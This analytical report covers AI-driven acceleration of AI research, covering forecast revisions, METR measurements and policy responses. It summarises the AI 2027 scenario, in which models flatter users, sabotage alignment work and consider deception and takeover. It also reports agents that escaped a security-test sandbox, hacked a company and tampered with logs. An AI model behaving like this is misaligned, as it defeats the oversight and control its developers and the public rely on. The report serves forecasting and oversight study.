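If AI is now speeding up AI research in general, OpenAI and Google should be going faster too. OpenAI's agents complete more research tasks than they did in the spring, but that shows better tools rather than faster progress in its models. Epoch's index shows little sign of a second speedup at OpenAI. In nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's models have kept improving at the rate they reached in 2024, and Anthropic took the lead by moving to a faster rate.

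An industry can also appear to accelerate when no company in it does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Progress at the capability frontier can speed up in the same way when a company that is improving faster overtakes the leader.

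A company can also appear to progress faster merely because it releases models more often. To guard against this, Epoch AI prepares the data for each capability metric in four ways, one of which is to draw a straight line between successive record-holders.

METR's time horizons, which cover only public models, doubled every 4.2 months on average between March 2025 and November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the current trend at 3.6 months. That would be a speedup of less than 1.2x, far short of a second doubling of the pace, and even that may only reflect METR's switch to harder tasks. But public models are behind internal ones, and METR's case for a lasting change at Anthropic depends partly on models the company has not released.

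Two research notes by METR use public records that no AI company controls. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, published in April 2026, METR classified human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Because the target stays fixed and every improvement is public, researchers can see whether record times are falling faster and who or what produced each record. The contest therefore offers evidence about cause that a capabilities index cannot. Its main limit is scale. Some of the most valuable algorithms help only in large training runs, and frontier companies have to make many decisions that never arise when training a tiny model.

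METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, used public series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Of the three, algorithms are closest to AI research. A rise in the other two would show that AI helps with intellectual work, but it wouldn't show that models are improving faster, because a company with enough compute can produce many more proofs or find many more software flaws by running an existing model on more problems. Discoveries could therefore surge even if the research loop were weak.

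## How far have forecasts moved when the assumed speedup changed?

Since publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have repeatedly revised their dates, twice mainly because they changed their estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario, according to *Introducing AI 2027*.

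In Davidson's 2023 model, allowing AI to contribute to its own improvement moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Later data on computing power and algorithms moved the date at least as far again, to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

Most revisions since *AI 2027* concern the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder.

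### The original model and its critic

Lifland and Jurkovic's model from April 2025 estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder, then shortened the wait to account for AI's help with research along the way. With median settings, the model gave dates in 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he didn't fully trust the model.

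In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of the model. The forecasters had put about 40 percent weight on an exponential curve and about 40 percent on one that grows faster than exponentially. They then adjusted both curves upwards to account for AI's help with research, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal objected that nobody had properly tested the resulting curves against past data, and that the adjustment brought the forecast date much closer.

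Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for errors. He accepted some points and promised changes to the write-up, but defended publishing the model because it showed the reasoning behind the scenario and gave others something to improve. That is a fair defence of publication, but it doesn't answer titotal's main objection. When a model's speedups come from its builders' judgment, its results show what follows from that judgment but aren't evidence that the judgment is right.

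### A speedup that the model calculates

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced both the timelines model and the takeoff model. Its speedup changes continuously instead of following fixed multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. At each point in a simulated future, the model calculates the speedup from how much coding humans and AI can do together, how many experiments that labour and the available compute allow, and how well the company chooses those experiments.

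The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages, which use the same formulas but differ in what AI has taken over.

1. AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time horizons to the level of an automated coder, allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.
2. AI automates research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and can replace all of them. This stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste when it begins, or if its taste improves quickly.
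3. AI does all the research. The loop accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise the explosion fizzles out and the company has to wait for more chips.

The model also limits the speedup from extra labour. Thomas Kwa, who studied the model closely, reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that its median setting for how easily labour replaces compute is −0.15, or an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, this caps the multiplier from labour alone at about 100. A higher multiplier has to come from better research taste, as in the original takeoff forecast.

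The new model put full coding automation in 2032, three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to assuming smaller speedups before coding is fully automated, and said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled experiment, because largely the same people, working from similar data, got a later date when they assumed less help from AI in the early years.

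Their personal forecasts moved less than the model's. With Lifland's own settings, the model gave late 2030. He pushed this back to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, which is about two years later than his previous median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. He had already discounted the old model, so correcting it changed his forecast less.

The forecast takeoff also became slower. The 2025 forecast had a median of 13 months and put the chance of a takeoff within a year at a little under half. With Lifland's settings, the later model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, partly because AI might also speed up chip design and production.

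### Keeping score against the story

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By July, more data had led them to raise the estimate to about 75 percent.

These averages combine very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, when the scenario had predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose only from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85 percent. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve originally published, which contained an error.

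AI's speedup of software research lagged far behind the other measures, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, so by this measure the real world was roughly eight months behind the scenario.

If everything in the story happened at 65 percent of its speed, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and with that included, their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. Slowing every event by the same factor is a reasonable first guess for compute or revenue. It is less suitable for a feedback loop, because if AI helps with research less than expected, the systems that would help more also arrive later.

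### Shorter again in spring and summer

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. Time horizons were growing faster than the three had expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three years is about 1.6 doublings from one year. At four months per doubling, this change accounted for roughly half a year of the forecast's shift of about a year and a half. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested that the dates were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed, and was told that this was basically correct.

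By August, the team had found a way to base the forecast on the speedup itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead take the gain from AI in coding speed, meaning the uplift minus 1, and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's settings were an uplift of 2x today, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

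log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That points to May 2028. The table changes one setting at a time.

| Setting changed | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x, as in Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs 32x, as in the full model | September 2028 |

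Doubling today's gain brings the forecast date forward by only five months, so uncertainty about the current speedup matters fairly little. The forecast depends more on how fast the gain is growing, which is harder to know. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which means the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Correcting for the unusually capable Mythos Preview lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

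*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also estimates the date from revenue and from time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but one person guessed the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favored its existing views.

The forecasters differed from each other by more than most of the revisions changed their dates. In the same month, all three used versions of the same model, but Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. From August on, the forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, whereas some earlier ones may have allowed for government intervention. Part of the movement since 2025 may therefore reflect this change in assumptions.

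### November's measured speedup

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave Lifland and colleagues their first outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up overall progress. They derived a 1.7x overall speedup due to AI from a doubled pace of progress, with perhaps 80 percent of the doubling attributed to AI. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

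Lifland and colleagues put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the lead depends heavily on how one converts between measures. If software provides half of all progress, an overall speedup of 1.7x means a progress multiplier of 2.4. *AI 2027* gives multipliers of 2 and 3 in January 2027, so the lead would be about two months. If Anthropic's research compute also grew in step with AI's help, as Tadepalli argues, the multiplier on fixed compute would be only about 1.6. *AI 2027* passes that level during 2026, so reality would be somewhat behind the scenario.

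The team responded by using several methods to revise its forecasts substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main limitation |
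|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Assumes no further acceleration |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate, but exponential growth may be too slow an assumption |
| Extend the level of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 | Assumes no further acceleration |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier |
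| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes a software explosion |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 | Relies on runs that the model considered unlikely |

Most of the dates fall in the second half of 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence, and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. If the company's recent pace was a temporary burst, most of the estimates are too early.

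The February date needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulated futures that reached 1.7x by November 2026. When so few runs qualify, they tend to have extreme settings. In the typical qualifying run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. Preliminary results from the evaluator P-Zero Research give this some support. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks whose answers can be checked, though choosing a research direction is a less checkable skill.

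Requiring the surviving runs to match a speedup of 1.2x in May as well led to later dates. The May figure matters because it sets the growth rate in a simple extrapolation. At 1.2x, the gain (the speedup minus 1) would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it kept multiplying at that rate, the overall speedup would reach 13x around the end of 2027. That speedup corresponds to the old multiplier of 25, and hence to a superhuman AI researcher. If the speedup in May had been 1.3x instead, the same calculation would give July 2028, and nobody measured the speedup precisely enough to tell the two apart.

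#### Why was the August model wrong?

Lifland and colleagues considered different settings and changes to the model itself, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding when AI is close to, but not yet at, full automation. The forecast depends on which assumption was wrong. If AI is more capable than the model assumed, the superhuman AI researcher is closer than it seemed. If AI is about as capable as expected but speeds up research more than expected, the same 1.7x speedup is weaker evidence of how close AI is to replacing the researchers.

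The measurement could also be less surprising than it looks. Under the square-root formula with unchanged compute, a multiplier of 2.4 needs a labour uplift of almost 6x, while Kokotajlo's August settings imply a coding uplift of 2.5x for November. If coding and labour uplift are treated as the same, putting 6x into the August formula moves the automated coder from May 2028 to September 2027. But if research compute rose in step with AI's help, the same multiplier would need an uplift of only 2.4x, and the date would stay at May 2028. Tadepalli's objection could therefore remove most of the reason for this part of the revision.

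Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also objects to the steps after the superhuman AI researcher. People with longer timelines often accept that AI research will be automated, which is what METR studied. They doubt that this would quickly lead to expertise in other fields, where AI has to collect data from the outside world, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that.

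Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction but goes further, updating strongly towards AI automating its own research soon and moderately towards an explosion afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. He also argues that much of the evidence was available months earlier and that many forecasters were therefore updating late.

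### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built his simpler model in February 2026, partly because the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters and was too sensitive to one of them. Changing the assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes could move that model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa leaves out time horizons and research taste. His model follows f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and he assumes that AI's part is so fast that it never holds them up. Amdahl's law then gives

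labour uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

so 50 percent automation gives 2x and 99 percent gives 100x. Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. More labour and compute improve the software, which raises effective compute and with it f. The curve is S-shaped, so f approaches 1 but never gets there. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between about 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute across Kwa's range.

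The median run of Kwa's model reaches 99 percent automation in late 2032. To be conservative, Kwa assumed that AI never takes over the last tasks, that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for slow human ones, and that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially. Even so, most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. He concludes that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

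The research loop has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date in Kwa's model. A rough calculation at the midpoints of his ranges reaches 99 percent automation in early 2033, and freezing AI's help at its January 2026 level delays this by only about nine months. Labour provides 12 to 35 percent of the combined effect of labour and compute, so even a 100x labour uplift raises research output less than threefold at the midpoints. Most of the progress comes from more compute. This agrees with Kwa's sensitivity analysis, in which labour's share barely affects the date, while diminishing returns and the pace at which better AI turns into automation affect it much more.

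Anthropic may already be ahead of Kwa's forecast, whose midpoints put labour uplift at about 2.3x in late 2026 and 4x at the end of 2027. In Kwa's model, an uplift of 4x or 5x today would bring 99 percent automation forward by perhaps a year or two, to around 2031, still well after the dates in the AI Futures Project's November update. The two models can start from the same speedup today and produce dates years apart because the AI Futures Model lets AI improve its research taste and eventually do every task.

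### Responsive or fragile?

| Date | Assumed or measured speedup | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Multiplier rises to 5 at the superhuman coder | Superhuman coder in 2027 to 2028 from the model, 2030 from Lifland |
| December 2025 | Smaller speedups before full coding automation | Automated coder in 2032 from the model |
| February 2026, grading | Research speedup far behind the story, overall progress at 65% of its pace | Takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029 if that pace continued, or mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff |
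| February 2026, Kwa | Labour uplift of 1.33x to 2x | 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 |
| April 2026 | No new estimate, but faster growth in time horizons | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Coding uplift of 2x, with the gain doubling every 5 months | Automated coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Overall speedup of 1.7x due to AI | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

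The forecasts were both responsive and fragile, in proportions that varied over time. The team graded its own predictions in public, moved its dates later when a better model supported doing so, and moved them earlier when AI improved faster than expected. It spent the winter of 2025 arguing for 2032, which is evidence that it was not defending a date for its own sake.

The December revision shows most clearly how fragile the forecasts are. Treating early speedups differently moved the date by three to five years, and new data contributed little to the change. The November revision responded to evidence, but its size depended on the model. At the end of 2025, the research speedup seemed about eight months behind the scenario in *AI 2027*, and 11 months later it seemed five months ahead. Either AI's help grew about twice as fast as in the scenario, or at least one of the estimates was badly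 off. Until companies measure the speedup in the same way every few months, a measurement error can move the forecast as much as a real change in AI.

The three revisions in 2026 all brought the dates forward. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, the direction of their next revision should be hard to guess, so a long run in one direction would suggest they were reacting too slowly. Three revisions are too few to show this, since three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz's complaint that people should have updated months earlier is plausible, but this record isn't enough to confirm it.

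The spread of these forecasts matters more to someone using them than the year does. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but the models don't justify treating it as settled, because a plausible correction for research compute can undo much of the latest change. The forecast may also never get a fair test, because a pause in AI research would remove the condition on which the 2027 date depends. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for such a pause as soon as possible.

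## How do faster multipliers change what governments and overseers can do?

A government needs a forecast date to know when to be ready, and the overall speedup to know how far AI will advance while it deliberates. At 1.7x, the speedup that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI in November 2026, a six-month inquiry spans as much AI progress as about ten months at the ordinary pace. At 50x, it spans as much as 25 years.

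| Overall speedup | Progress multiplier, if software is half of progress | Ordinary progress during a six-month inquiry | Time AI needs for a year of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.7x | 2.4 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 5x | 9 | 2.5 years | 10 weeks |
| 50x | 99 | 25 years | 1 week |

An inquiry's finding that a company broke a promise remains true however fast AI progresses. But if the inquiry concludes that a model can't help build a weapon, the company may have replaced that model before the inquiry publishes.

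### From the superhuman coder to a 6–4 vote

In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain becomes secretive before it has a superhuman coder. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, and only 200 of its researchers and 50 officials know what the model can do. Ten of the 200 work on alignment, or making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. When Agent-3 takes over the coding in March, America's allies do not know about it. OpenBrain has agreed to let the UK's AI safety institute see models before deployment, but it counts only use outside the company as deployment.

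The safety team then tries to align Agent-3. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. After months of testing, it passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can tell true answers from false ones. On other questions it still flatters its users, and the team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, so the team knows most about a model that no longer leads the research. Agent-3 now has to monitor Agent-4, which is more capable and has internal reasoning that Agent-3 can't read.

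Outside review comes late and covers only Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, instead of Agent-3 itself. OpenBrain gives external evaluators one week with Agent-3-mini in July, before releasing it. They find that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon, and OpenBrain relies on its safeguards to prevent this. Rival companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support.

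In August, officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where someone detects something suspicious. A month later, the safety team finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

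The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks the team's memo. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, as TBPN Digest (2025) summarises it, the government centralises the country's compute and brings outside overseers and researchers into OpenBrain, which switches to AI designs that leave a readable record of their reasoning.

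According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The officials' behaviour is therefore more than one writer's invention, but people in a game don't face the pressures of a real crisis.

### The same events at lower speeds

The comparison below is this report's analysis, because the AI Futures Project has not published a test of how this plot depends on the multipliers. It converts the story's multipliers to overall speedups, estimating values for the months between the published figures. From March to the end of September, AI makes about 62 months of ordinary progress, including 25 in September. The table shows how long the same progress would take at constant speeds.

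| Part of the story | In the story | At 5x | At 1.7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to the release of Agent-3-mini | 4 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Release of Agent-3-mini to Agent-4 | 2 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| Agent-4 to the committee's vote | 1 month | 5 months | 15 months |
| Whole period | 7 months | 12 months | 37 months |

This assumes that OpenBrain builds the same systems but that they speed up research less, which could happen if scarce compute limits research more than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. It also assumes the vote comes at the same level of AI capability.

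The largest difference is in the last step. At 1.7x, a six-month inquiry into Agent-4 could finish nine months before the vote. At 5x, it would finish about a month after the vote, and a committee could perhaps wait that long. In the story, it would end in spring 2028, long after Agent-5 begins advising senior officials. At the lower speeds, the safety team could also finish testing one model before the next arrived, and evaluators could ask for a second week.

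OpenBrain would still keep its models secret if the AI research loop were slower, because it hides them to keep its lead and protect them from theft, and both reasons apply at any speed. Keeping the secret would be harder, though, since 250 people would have to stay quiet for years instead of months. The rivalry with China would also continue. China steals Agent-2 in February, before the superhuman coder exists, and in November the President rejects a Chinese offer of a pause because America is winning, a reason that more time would not have changed.

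Doubts about alignment can also arise without a fast loop. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewards success at tasks and mostly can't distinguish honesty from the appearance of it. Real companies have had a related problem at much lower speedups. Chan and colleagues describe how, in 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests in isolation, coordinated through an improvised message board. They gained internet access without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

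These problems coincide with a decision that can't wait only when the research loop is fast. The public learns about Agent-4 only a month after it arrives, a delay that would be harmless at the ordinary pace of progress. One week of outside testing is too short at any pace, but that matters less if evaluators can correct their mistakes before the company builds a stronger system.

A research speedup of only 1.7x would give governments much more time to respond, but also less reason to do so. In the story, officials find even a 2x or 3x speedup easy to dismiss, and the White House takes the explosion seriously only when the multiplier reaches 25.

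### What forecasters expected from a threefold speedup

The most direct research on whether faster AI progress leads to extreme events is METR's pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, published in August 2025. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. To meet that threshold, progress would have to average three times the 2018–2024 pace for two years. The doubled pace that METR later estimated at Anthropic would fall short if it were measured against the same baseline.

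METR also asked how these forecasts would change if AI reached certain levels of research skill. Assuming AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5 and 18 percent. Assuming success at day-long tasks changed neither group's forecasts much, since many respondents already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold speedup more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

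The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR chose four extreme events as signs of upheaval, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent.

Telling respondents to assume a threefold or even tenfold speedup raised experts' and superforecasters' estimates by similar proportions, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. If both had doubled, for example, 18 percent would have become 36 and 0.5 percent would have become 1. Experts generally thought that a threefold speedup implied artificial general intelligence, which would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on this, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

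The medians are fragile because the survey had 18 respondents, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the pattern suggests that measuring the speedup better would not settle how much governments should worry. The survey also leaves out the kind of failure in *AI 2027*, where a committee loses control of an AI months before anyone outside could see the effects in energy statistics or deaths.

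### Can oversight keep up?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and having informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. A company can have enough staff and tools for good oversight and still not use them, for instance because checking takes time.

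Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI frees researchers from routine work, leaves detailed logs and can be monitored constantly in ways that people would not accept. But it also produces more code and experiments to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to find errors in it. If a company employs fewer researchers, fewer people are in a position to object to its decisions. When progress is fast, each decision to train a model is also riskier because the next model may be much more capable.

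Suppose a team can review everything its company produces. AI then triples the output, while better tools double what each reviewer can check. The team can now review only two thirds of the work. If the company also moves half the reviewers to other projects, the share falls to one third. A company could therefore honestly report that AI has greatly improved its oversight while a growing share of its work goes unreviewed.

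The paper proposes measurements but has no data on whether oversight is keeping up. It recommends that companies track how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert controls. Companies could also re-examine past work to see how many defects reviewers missed. No single measure is enough, but if AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers missed more defects, a company would have good reason to slow down. The paper suggests confidential reporting to governments because some figures are commercially sensitive.

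In the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, which has some of the same authors, Chan and colleagues go further, arguing that governments should gain visibility into automated research, develop ways to steer and constrain it, and prepare society for its effects. They want governments to consider independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally, and limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify what to report. This gap resembles the loophole that keeps the UK institute uninformed in *AI 2027*.

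These measures have to be in place before the explosion starts, because normal policymaking would be too slow afterwards. At the tenfold pace that the paper describes as possible, a quarterly report would cover what used to be two and a half years of progress. Even a good reporting system would therefore need more frequent reports as research speeds up.

### A doubled pace as a policy threshold

Anthropic already treats a speedup as a warning sign in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Cotra explains that the July 2026 version has a threshold with two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly due to AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

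Anthropic's position changed quickly. In August, it estimated in its public risk report that the speedup was below 2x. In early November, it warned in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued from METR's assessment that it already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a new filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

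No one can estimate the multiplier precisely enough for a sharp threshold at 2x. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers of Anthropic's August report better than "less than two", and the interval around METR's own main estimate extends well above and below 2. A company that waits until the whole interval is above 2 could pass the threshold long before acknowledging it.

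Measurement also takes time. METR's review took about eleven weeks. If the pace was 2x at the start and the gain above 1x doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding uplift, the pace would have reached about 2.4x by the end. Letting Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it has observed is a sensible way to compensate for this delay.

The condition about causes is harder to justify. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute produced much of the acceleration, Anthropic could argue that AI alone had not doubled the pace. Knowing the cause helps predict whether the loop will continue without more chips, but it matters little to an overseer, because at 2x a six-month inquiry spans a year of ordinary progress either way. A threshold based on pace alone would be easier to apply and harder to dispute.

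### Why six weeks buys two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The team thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

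The difference arises because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better training methods, and a run that starts later can use them. A simple example, separate from the AI Futures Project's model, shows how these improvements can make up for most of the six weeks.

1. Software efficiency would normally triple in a year, and AI makes software progress 2.4 times as fast. Over six weeks, training becomes about 1.36 times as efficient.
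2. A training run that would have taken 13 weeks now takes 9.6 to produce an equally good model. That model arrives 2.6 weeks late instead of six.
3. Until then, research continues with the older model. If the new one would have raised the overall speedup from 1.7x to 1.9x, the company loses about half a week of ordinary progress, which takes about two days to make up at 1.9x.

The result depends on how much the new model would help. If it would have doubled the speedup to 3.4x, the delay would set research back about nine days. Stopping research altogether for six weeks would set it back the full six weeks, or more if rivals or suppliers couldn't resume at once.

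A waiting period acts on the loop more directly, because the company can train a new model but can't use it to improve later models until the period ends. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed that legislation require 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. Repeating a short wait with each new model therefore delays progress much more than postponing one training run.

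Besides postponing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from research on capabilities and efficiency to projects that include alignment. A hundred people working for six weeks provide about 12 person-years of effort, while OpenBrain's alignment team in the story has ten people. Whether this work makes the next model safer depends on what they find, and the two-to-three-day estimate doesn't measure that.

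### Acting early, or deciding faster

Governments and companies can begin deciding before an explosion starts. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). *AI 2040* also relies on a deal made before the explosion.

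Early rules save time because officials can debate them before AI research speeds up and only have to apply them afterward. If a law already required a company to stop using a model after certain warning signs, a committee would only have to establish that the signs were present. Such a rule can fail if its trigger is vague. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and the government have a shutdown system a month before they need it, but its trigger is anything "suspicious", and leaders who want to continue can dispute what that means. A useful rule would have to specify what evidence triggers it and name someone outside the company who can act on that evidence.

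Institutions could also use AI to work faster, as Chan and colleagues recommend. AI can read documents, test models and draft options in hours, but hearings, negotiations and legal challenges are harder to speed up. Suppose half of a six-month inquiry is analysis, and AI makes that half ten times as fast. The inquiry would then take 3.3 months. If AI progress were running at five times its ordinary pace, more than 16 months' worth would still occur during the inquiry. To limit that to six months' worth, the inquiry would have to finish in about five weeks.

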